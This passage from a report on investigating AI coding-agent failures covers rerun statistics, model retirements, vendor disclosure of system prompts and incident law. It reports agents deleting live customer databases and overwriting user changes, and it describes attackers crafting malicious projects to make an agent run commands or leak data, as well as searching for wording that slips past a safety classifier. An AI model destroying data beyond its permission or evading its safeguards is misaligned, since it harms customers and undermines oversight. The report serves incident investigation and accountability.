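where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*. The opposite result, with eight or nine deletions in the other group, would have been equally surprising, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.029. Most researchers would call that significant, since the usual threshold is 0.05.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The rates, 20 and 2.5 per cent, differ by 17.5 percentage points, but an approximate 95 per cent interval for that difference (by Newcombe's method) runs from about 3 to 32 points. If the counts had been 4 and 1, the *p*-value would have been 0.36, even though one rate would still be four times the other.

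Detecting small differences between low failure rates takes far more runs. The outsider would need about 2,300 runs in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

The threshold also applies only to a single planned comparison. Someone who tests the removal of ten harmless lines, one at a time, has up to about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant also makes a false alarm more likely. The outsider should choose the number of runs in advance and confirm any surprising result with new runs.

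### What more runs can't fix

A very large test of the reconstruction can still give the wrong failure rate for the product. Let *r* be the reconstruction's failure rate and *r* + *d* the product's, where *d* is unknown. More runs give a more precise estimate of *r*, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about *d*.

If the reconstruction fails in 2,000 of 10,000 runs, its failure rate, *r*, is 20 per cent, give or take 0.8 points. If the outsider has good reason to think that *d*, the difference between the product's failure rate and the reconstruction's, is at most ten points in either direction, the product's rate could be anywhere between about 9 and 31 per cent. Unlimited runs would narrow that range only to between 10 and 30 per cent.

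Usually the outsider can't even set a limit of ten points. A hidden rule that blocks deletions would bring the product's rate to zero, and a hidden instruction to work fast could raise it well above the reconstruction's. A single line can also have a different effect in the reconstruction than in the product. Anthropic found that its word limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so someone who tested the limits without those changes might have found no harm.

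The outsider can run the current product and compare its failure rate directly with the reconstruction's, but this measures *d* only for the current version. After a few hundred runs, a recorded request from someone who experienced the failure is probably more useful than another thousand runs.

### Selected incidents and selected reruns

An incident becomes news because it went badly, so we can learn very little from it about how often the product fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run an agent ten million times a month and it deletes live data once in a million runs. About ten customers a month would lose data, and some of them would post about it. An outsider would need about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one deletion. Seeing none in 300 runs is almost exactly what we would expect whether or not the customers are telling the truth.

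A failure's rarity in reruns is no reason to reject a report of it, because even three hundred sessions without the failure can't show that the reported one didn't happen. A trace showing that the agent never ran the command would refute the report.

A high failure rate in a reconstruction can be just as misleading. Windsurf's cancer prompt might well make a model behave strangely in every run, but that wouldn't explain any user's complaint if the prompt was never in production.

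Outsiders select their results too. If 50 people each try a task once and the failure rate is 2 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them sees the failure. That person is the most likely to post a screenshot. The same thing happens when one person tries 50 variations of a prompt and publishes the one that triggered the failure.

Counting publicised incidents doesn't show which model is most dangerous either, unless you also know how much people use each model. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell says OpenAI accounts for around 5 per cent of the editor's model traffic. If 5 per cent of Cursor incidents involved OpenAI's models, that would be about average for their usage, not a sign that they were unusually safe.

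### Versions and models that disappear

An outsider may be unable to recreate the original conditions even with good evidence of what they were. Claude Code gets a new version almost every day, and automatic updates can replace the version under investigation before anyone has tested it. Saving the installer and switching off these updates helps, but it doesn't preserve the model, which runs on the vendor's servers.

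OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the model whose Codex instructions contained the goblin lines, in April 2026 and announced in September that it would remove the model from Codex on 14 October for all subscription plans (IT之家, *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线*, 2026). Users were to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

The removal very probably happened, though an announcement doesn't prove that it happened on time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 is to leave Codex on 23 December, and quotes OpenAI as saying it will "continue to retire models that are two generations back". It would be odd to remove GPT-5.6 and keep its predecessor. Anyone who switched to GPT-5.6 Sol in October, as advised, therefore had about ten weeks before having to switch again.

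GPT-5.5 was still available outside Codex. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) found no shutdown date for it in OpenAI's API at the beginning of December. It may also still work in Codex with an API key. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4's removal from Codex, it exempted people who use an API key instead of signing in with ChatGPT, according to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes. If the same exception applies to GPT-5.5, only people using an API key can still run the goblin ablation.

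What happens to a request for a retired model depends on the company:

- OpenAI's API returns an error. GPT-5, including its dated versions, was due to shut down there on 11 December.
- Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).
- In June, ChatGPT moved existing conversations from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 without notice, about two months before the listed shutdown date, if Daniel Vaughan's *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* (2026) is right.

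An error is the best of these for an investigator, though the least convenient for most customers. Under Google's arrangement, someone could repeat Zhao and colleagues' Gemini 2.5 Pro runs with an unchanged script and get results from a different model.

Replacement models don't always support the old settings either. GPT-5 had a "minimal" effort level, which GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna lack. The lowest level on GPT-6.2 Sol, the recommended replacement for GPT-5, is "low". A user who ran GPT-5 at minimal effort can't recreate that condition on any of these three models.

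The original model in the PocketOS case, Claude Opus 4.6, may also be retired soon. It is one of several models for which Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement dates, and TecAdmin puts those dates between late November 2026 and February 2027. Retirement could come later, but it's safest to rerun the deletion before late November 2026.

A product can also lose access to a model because of a dispute between two companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the editor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date and said Cursor would get no new models before then. OpenAI said it was doing this because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

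OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, which *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a reversal. By then SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build, which now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

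If OpenAI had gone ahead, outsiders could have connected their own API keys to Cursor, but only for some features. Tom's Guide lists the command-line version, cloud agents and automatic model selection among the features that wouldn't have worked. An outsider who wants to run a task 299 times would probably use the command-line version, so automated testing with OpenAI's models would have become much harder.

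The agreement may also have changed test conditions. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how people use the models and their outputs, and improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Neither company has explained what these are. If any of them act on individual requests, the same model in the same editor could behave differently before and after 2 December.

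### What a reproduction report should state

Other people can check a reproduction, or repeat it after the product has changed, only if they know how the outsider did it. A report should state:

- the product's name and version at the time, and the dates of the failure and of the runs
- the model's exact identifier, as the API returned it, with the effort setting and the method of signing in
- the source, date and version of every copied prompt and tool definition, and which gaps the outsider filled by guessing
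- the project's starting state, including rule files and saved notes, and the user's messages word for word
- the permission mode, rules and sandbox, and how the script answered requests for approval
- how the reconstruction compared with the product on ordinary tasks
- the definition of a failure, who classified the runs, and whether they knew which arm they were looking at
- the number of failures and runs in each arm, with intervals
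- how many runs the outsider excluded, and why
- every other prompt or variation the outsider tried, including those that didn't produce the failure

Excluded runs can be a large part of the total. Zhao and colleagues' final analysis covers only 1,794 of a possible 5,040 runs, but they report this, so readers can judge whether it matters.

The outsider should also publish the traces, after removing passwords and customer data. Someone may later want to look for a cause that nobody suspected at the time.

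For the web shop, a careful conclusion might read: "In our reconstruction, the model deleted the customer table in 8 of 40 runs with the line about not asking questions and in 1 of 40 without it. All runs started from the same point in the owner's session. The current product deleted nothing in 30 full sessions, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. We don't know whether the line was in the prompt on the day of the deletion." The vendor would have a hard time disputing this conclusion, which claims less than "leaked prompt makes agent delete databases".

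## What vendors publish, what they withhold, and the arguments on each side

The vendor of the web shop's agent could check its records to see whether the suspected line was in the prompt on the day of the deletion. Whether an outsider can find out depends largely on the product. The table shows what the makers of six coding agents disclosed in late 2026.

| Product | System prompt | Tool definitions | Permission code | History of changes | Session records |
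| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | No official copy, but customers can export it | Same | Closed; Anthropic documents the rules and modes | Changelog for the product, no official archive of prompts | Session files; full requests if the customer turns on export |
| Cursor | Leaked copies only | No official copy known | Closed; Cursor documents the run modes | Dated product versions, no archive of prompts known | No export of full requests known |
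| Replit Agent | Undated leaked copy only | No official copy known | Closed | No archive of prompts known | No export of full requests known |
| Codex CLI | Published, except for a message on OpenAI's server | In the open client | In the open client | Public repository | Anyone can add logging; the model's reasoning is encrypted |
| Zed | Published | In the open code | In the open code | Public repository | Anyone can add logging |
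| Mistral Vibe | Published | In the open code | In the open code | Public repository | Anyone can add logging |

(Vibe is a command-line agent from the French company Mistral. Its entries follow Willison's description of the source code at its release in December 2025. The entries for Cursor and Replit are the least certain, because either company may have published something that few people have noticed.)

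A vendor's published prompt can save an investigator a lot of guessing. Suppose Zed's agent threw away changes that a user had made by hand. Zed's published prompt tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the task, and to ask the user only if the project lacks the necessary information or going ahead would be risky. It also forbids the model to overwrite, remove or revert changes it didn't make, unless the user explicitly asks. The investigator would know that the model had broken a rule, and might suspect that the instruction to finish without asking had contributed. After the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, outsiders had little more than the agent's own account of which rules it had received.

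### What Claude Code's customers can see

In September 2025, Anthropic stated in its documentation that it didn't publish Claude Code's system prompt on its website. But customers can read the prompt that their own copy of Claude Code sends by turning on `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, a setting that records every request and reply in full, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* states that the recorded requests include the system prompt, the messages and the tools. Anthropic doesn't provide an official, dated copy of the prompt that anybody can look up later.

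If the web shop's agent had been Claude Code with this setting on, the outsider could have searched the recorded request for the suspected line. Claude Code can also export each permission decision. From version 2.1.301, that record includes the permission mode and, if the classifier reviewed the call, its verdict. It logs every change of mode separately, so nobody has to rely on the owner's memory of those changes. The log also includes the effort setting.

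All of this recording is off by default, so it only helps customers who turned it on before the failure. There is a good reason to leave it off: the recorded requests contain the whole conversation, which may include passwords and customer data. Claude Code removes the model's earlier reasoning from these records, and it cuts off long requests at 60 kilobytes unless the customer saves them as files.

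Claude Code's record of a permission decision also has no field that identifies the rule or setting responsible, as Anthropic confirms. If a rule in a settings file refuses a tool call, the record gives the source of the decision as `config`, a label also used for decisions made by the permission mode or the classifier. Versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could export a more detailed "safety event", which distinguished, for example, a company-wide rule from one in the user's own settings. Version 2.1.312 removed this event, and no setting turns it back on.

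Outsiders can also test the prompt without reading it. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* describes a Claude Agent SDK preset, `claude_code`, that loads the same system prompt as the command-line program. A tester can compare it with the SDK's minimal prompt, which covers little more than tool calling, to measure the full prompt's effect. The tester can also remove parts of the prompt, either with a custom output style or with a setting, documented by Anthropic, that removes the git instructions and the snapshot of the project's git status. The tester has to keep track of which prompt is in use, because some sessions run on a shorter version.

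These tests use genuine text, unlike most reconstructions. But they remove whole blocks of it, so they couldn't have isolated the April 2026 word limits.

### Anthropic's chat prompts are a different text

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its chat products. In August 2024 Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced that the company would log changes to the default prompts on claude.ai and in its mobile apps. He didn't explain why, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish such prompts, although he had earlier discussed the Grok prompts that xAI put on GitHub.

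It would be a mistake to use these chat prompts to investigate Claude Code, though someone looking for "Claude's system prompt" could easily do so. One from November 2025, for example, includes a line saying that Claude needn't apologise to a person who is unnecessarily rude. If an outsider used that prompt to study how coding agents answer an angry customer whose database they have deleted, the model might apologise less than it would in the product, because of a line the product may not contain.

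The published texts don't fully document the chat products either. Anthropic says in *System prompts* that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. Updates to the chat prompts don't apply to Anthropic's API, so they don't show what Cursor sends to Claude.

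### Competition and imitation

Anthropic gave no reason when it said it didn't publish Claude Code's prompt. Its comments on the source code leak of March 2026 were about how the mistake happened, so the arguments for secrecy come mostly from other people.

VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" and put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion. It expected competitors to use the code to build similar agents for a fraction of the cost. Most of its examples are program code, such as the memory system and the checks on shell commands, so its argument supports withholding source code more than it supports withholding prompts.

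Prompts can be valuable by themselves, though. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which it said was powered by custom system instructions written with teachers. Willison was struck that a company could create a whole new feature this way. A competitor with the text would have had much of the feature. (He got what he thought was the real prompt by asking ChatGPT for it.)

The best reply is that competitors can already get most of this text from recorded requests or from Piebald's list. Withholding an official copy delays a rival's engineers by a few hours at most. It is a bigger obstacle for an investigator, who needs to know which text was in use on a particular day and may not be able to prove it.

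OpenAI and Mistral publish their agents' prompts, but they also make the models, so they have less to lose if somebody copies the text. Zed is a better test of whether other vendors can publish, because its agent doesn't depend on Zed owning the model. The agent's prompt has a blank for the model's name, and the company advertises the agent with the words "No black boxes, no secret sauce." Zed's example shows that a company in its position can choose to publish, but not that doing so is harmless, since we don't know how many customers, if any, Zed has lost to imitators.

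### Misuse of knowledge about safeguards

VentureBeat also warned that attackers could use the leaked code to design malicious projects that trick Claude Code into running commands or sending data out before the user sees a warning. This is a serious concern because an attacker with the code can test attacks on their own machine until one works.

The strength of the argument depends on the safeguard. A deny rule or a sandbox should still work when the attacker knows about it. Anthropic publishes the order in which Claude Code applies its rules and warns that its patterns for shell commands have limits. Zed also discloses a weakness, stating in its prompt that on Windows the sandbox can't restrict a command to particular sites, so if the user approves access to github.com, the command can reach the whole internet. Attackers can read this, but so can a user deciding whether to approve the request.

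A classifier is harder to defend once its instructions are public, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. A vendor could reasonably publish the coding model's prompt and withhold the classifier's. It may be too late to withhold Claude Code's, since Piebald's list already includes long instructions for a security monitor. Cursor's classifier runs on Cursor's servers, so secrecy could still protect it.

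### Frequent change

A vendor could also object that prompts change too often to publish, and that an outdated official copy might mislead people more than a leaked one, because they would trust it more. xAI's published prompts, for example, lacked the wording the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

Willison proposed that xAI's public repository update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. Open-source agents get most of this benefit without extra work, because the program uses the text in the repository. Anthropic could probably build on work it has already done. After the problems of spring 2026, it built tools that make changes to Claude Code's prompt easier to review and audit, and promised to evaluate every change on each model.

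### The case for openness

In a post that has since disappeared, Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, wrote that the company didn't protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Willison wants the hidden prompt he found behind GPT-5's API to be published too. As a customer, he wrote, "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model".

For investigating failures, the better argument for publishing prompts is that outsiders find faults the vendor has missed. Anthropic thanked the people who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems of that spring. They did this without an official prompt, but they reported symptoms, and Anthropic still had to find the causes. With a dated prompt, users could at least have checked whether the text had changed when their results got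 worse.

Voluntary disclosure after the fact can also omit details needed to reproduce a failure. In its own explanation, Anthropic quotes the word limits but not the "other prompt changes" that it says made them harmful, so an outsider can't recreate the combination from that account.

### Fingerprints, archives, delays and supervised access

A vendor could also disclose enough to help investigators without publishing everything at once. Dated archives of Anthropic's chat prompts already exist. The other three measures, as described here, come from this report's own analysis, not from its sources.

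A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. The vendor could include fingerprints of the system prompt and the tool list in every session log. Somebody with a leaked copy of either could then check whether it matched the one used in the failed session. If Replit had done this, Lemkin could have used his log to check whether the undated prompt in x1xhlol's collection was the one his agent received. Two customers could also compare logs to see whether the vendor had given them different prompts.

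The vendor would have to compute the fingerprint without details such as the working directory, the shell and the operating system version. Claude Code's prompt normally includes these, so a fingerprint of the whole prompt would be different for almost every user. Leaving them out looks feasible, because the Claude Agent SDK already has an option that moves them into the first user message, making the system prompt identical across machines. The server would also have to return a fingerprint for anything it adds.

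Researchers can use a fingerprint to check a copy they already have, but not to obtain one. If the fingerprints differ, nobody can tell from them whether the copy has an extra comma or lacks the rule against deleting data. Vendors may also dislike publishing fingerprints because people could use them to confirm that a leaked copy is real.

An archive gives outsiders the text of the prompts, with dates. Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's chat archive page into files with artificial dates, then browsed the changes between the Opus 4.6 and 4.7 prompts. A similar archive for Claude Code would have shown the word limits as soon as Anthropic added them. It could still omit conditional passages and live experiments, as the chat archive omits the versions for web search, and readers would have to trust the vendor's account of what it includes.

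Delayed publication is a possible compromise, but it would protect less than vendors might hope. If Anthropic had published the last 1.x prompt for Claude Code when it released version 2.0, the delay would have hidden only seven of the new prompt's 169 lines. The other 162 were already in the old prompt, by the line counts in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*. The delay would slow investigators but not stop them. If Cursor had published each prompt after 90 days, Crane could have read the April prompt by late July, while Opus 4.6 was still available for a rerun.

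Under supervised access, an independent investigator would confidentially examine the vendor's records of one incident and publish the conclusions. This is the only one of the four measures that could cover permission code, server-side messages and experiments. In Replit's case, the investigator could find out how the agent's commands reached live data. The customer would have to agree, because the records contain their data.

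The public would have to trust the investigator for much of the result. The investigator could reduce this reliance by quoting the lines that mattered and answering specific questions, such as which permission mode was on. It would also help if someone besides the vendor had a say in choosing the investigator.

### What incident databases record

Public incident databases contain very little of this information. *Incident 1469*, the AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS, lists the date, a description, the companies allegedly involved, those harmed and the systems implicated. It names Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and Railway's API, but has no field for Cursor's version, the system prompt, the tools, the effort setting or the run mode.

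The entry also has risk categories, filled in by software, which list the main cause as "AI" and the type of failure as a lack of capability or robustness. None of the categories covers Crane's criticism of Railway. The entry links to three news reports, at least two of which relay Crane's account.

The database lets people add "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known case. This could help investigators find repeated failures. But without the scaffold's details, nobody can reliably tell whether two deletions by Cursor had the same cause. Even a few optional fields for the product version, model, permission mode and whether a trace exists would make the comparison much easier.

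The OECD's incident monitor, which the same page links to, collects and classifies incidents automatically from news reports, so it can only include scaffold details that a journalist has already published.

### Legal duties after an incident

The main AI laws on incident reporting don't give customers a right to see an agent's prompt or settings. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. In the PocketOS case, that duty would fall on Anthropic, which made the model, but it isn't clear that deleting a database that was later recovered would count as serious. The European Commission can also demand documents and access to a model. This is a form of supervised access, but the customer doesn't see the results.

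The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to requiring disclosure of the system prompt. Companies that sign it agree to analyze the cause of each incident they report, including the inputs that contributed to the harmful output. A thorough report should therefore cover the system prompt, but it goes to the authorities, not the public.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the deletions at Replit and PocketOS wouldn't normally qualify.

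Product liability law may help some people more. New EU rules, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order a company to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. They cover destroyed data only for private individuals, and only if the data wasn't for professional use, so a business like PocketOS would rely on its contract or an ordinary lawsuit. A court might then order the vendor to hand over the prompt and logs, though possibly under terms that prevent the business from publishing them.
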